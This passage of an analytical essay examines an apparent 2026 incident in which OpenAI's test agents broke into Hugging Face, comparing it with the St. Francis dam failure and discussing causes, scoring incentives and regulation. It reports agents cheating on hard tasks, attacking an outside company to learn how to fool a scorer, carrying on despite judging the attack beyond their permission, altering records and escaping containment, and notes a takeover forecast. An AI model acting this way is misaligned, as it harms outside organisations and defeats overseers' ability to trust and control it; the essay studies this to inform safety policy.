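The transcripts were also too long for the three investigators to read, so they had other AI agents read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as American air-crash investigators, by law if necessary.

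Even limited access let outside investigators correct the first explanation. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce them. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer made no such check. The correction came within six weeks, while the mistaken diagnosis of St. Francis lasted for decades.

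### Whether the cause will recur

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, checked its own records after the attack and found three incidents in which its models had also broken into outside organisations. The attack was therefore not just one company's unusual mistake, which would have been of little use as a lesson. Cheating is also common. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, cites a finding that at least one in six apparent successes by leading models on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

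OpenAI's data suggest that very hard tasks encourage it. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these 198 may be impossible. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the scoring was probably one of the causes. He and two co-authors found that admitting defeat and getting caught cheating counted equally as failures for an agent, according to Financiarul.

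A simple model shows how such scoring could encourage cheating. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for success and nothing for an honest failure, and a cheat goes undetected with probability p. If getting caught costs nothing, cheating on an impossible task earns p points on average, which is always better than giving up. If getting caught costs c points, then:

average gain from cheating = p − (1 − p) × c

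Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the penalty, c, is greater than p / (1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of getting away with it. The penalty needed is about 0.11 points for an agent that gets away with it one time in ten, but more than 9 points for one that does so nine times in ten. Developers could therefore stop cheating in a weak system and see it return in a stronger one that is caught less often, even though they had understood the cause correctly. A penalty also works only on the cheating they catch, so Wentworth's problem applies here too.

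Developers could avoid part of this by rewarding an agent for reporting that a task looks impossible. That lesson seems likely to apply to larger failures too, because the reward removes a reason to cheat instead of relying on detection. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet been able to check how much of the behaviour came from the scoring and how much from earlier training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and thinks this could take weeks or months.

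### Whether it was only poor security

Some security specialists saw nothing new in the attack. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Klonick argues that OpenAI turned an embarrassing lapse into an advertisement by describing its models as too capable to contain. She thinks the evidence shows an ordinary company cutting corners, and fears that talk of rogue machines will lead Congress to the wrong remedies. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, also emphasises poor monitoring and governance.

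Klonick wrote four weeks before the detailed reports came out. The reports strengthen her case against OpenAI, which had seen warning signs since May and didn't know for a week that its agents had attacked another company. They also make it less plausible that OpenAI had exaggerated what the agents did. Hundreds of agents had divided up the work, and many took risks with their own tasks to help the others. Some wrote that the attack was probably outside what they were allowed to do, but carried on.

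Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes how the company at first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and later as a result of misaligned behaviour. If Klonick is right that the main fault was carelessness, the prospects for learning are fairly good, because engineers already know many of the remedies. The September escape came after OpenAI had tightened its security, which could mean that the company was still careless or that the agents were getting harder to contain.

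### Who can require changes

OpenAI made most of these changes voluntarily, so another company could choose not to make them. Peter Wallich, a policy expert who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, said that most AI regulation doesn't cover systems a company uses only internally (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). The model mainly responsible for the July attack was used only internally.

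In June, the US government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. That was quick, but it depended on officials deciding to act and on a law written for another purpose.

Two bills in Congress would create more regular powers. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the attack. He and Ted Lieu presented the AI Kill Switch Act on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The second bill would make large developers report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The attack gave them an occasion to present it, but they had probably begun work on it earlier, since bills usually take more than a day to draft.

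A shutdown switch would have helped little in July until OpenAI knew it needed one. An automatic switch could have saved two hours in September.

Illinois and California passed AI audit laws in 2026. These may not have been responses to the Hugging Face incident, because state legislatures often spend months on a bill. California's registration of engineers was likewise already under way before the St. Francis dam failed. The state's 1929 dam law is easier to connect with that failure, because it ended the exemption that had kept St. Francis from outside review.

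An audit lets outsiders look for faults, but an auditor who can only write a report has less power than the State Engineer, who could stop a dam. To match the 1929 law, an AI audit law would have to cover models that a company never releases and let someone halt a training run or a test when the audit goes badly. Auditors would also need to return often, since a developer can change a model much faster than a city can raise a dam.

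California's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK cautions that the allegation doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, other developers had no chance to learn from about two-thirds of the incidents.

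The state is seeking an injunction and up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If each incident counted as one violation, each defendant could be fined up to $200,000 for 80 incidents. The injunction would therefore probably matter much more than the fine.

### How much time there is

After a dam failed, engineers usually had years to improve similar dams. The Army Corps of Engineers stopped work on Ririe Dam for a year when the rock turned out to be worse than expected. By contrast, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run two days after it published its report on Hugging Face, and the September escape came 23 days after the restart.

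Some of the available time had already passed. In April Anthropic reported that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of its test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. The report was deep in a 244-page document, and *What Makes a Warning Shot?* criticizes how little reaction it drew. Outsiders also tend to study older systems. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 the models inside companies were about two months ahead of those the public could use.

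Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack may be the last warning this clear. She expects that within about six months AI agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and she considers it plausible that this could grow into a takeover. Her personal forecast assumes both very fast progress and agents much more interested in deceiving people than the ones in this attack were. Kapoor and Narayanan draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same attack, because people discovered the misbehaviour while the agents were still bad at hiding it.

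Cotra's own mistakes are some evidence that even specialists find these systems hard to anticipate. She lists five things she had wrong when she began the investigation, including how many agents took part, what their goals were and how far they would go to alter their records. But she was working from incomplete reports, so her mistakes don't fairly show whether anyone could have predicted the attack from earlier failures. A fairer way to find out would be to write down now what the next model will do in the same test and which of OpenAI's new safeguards will hold.
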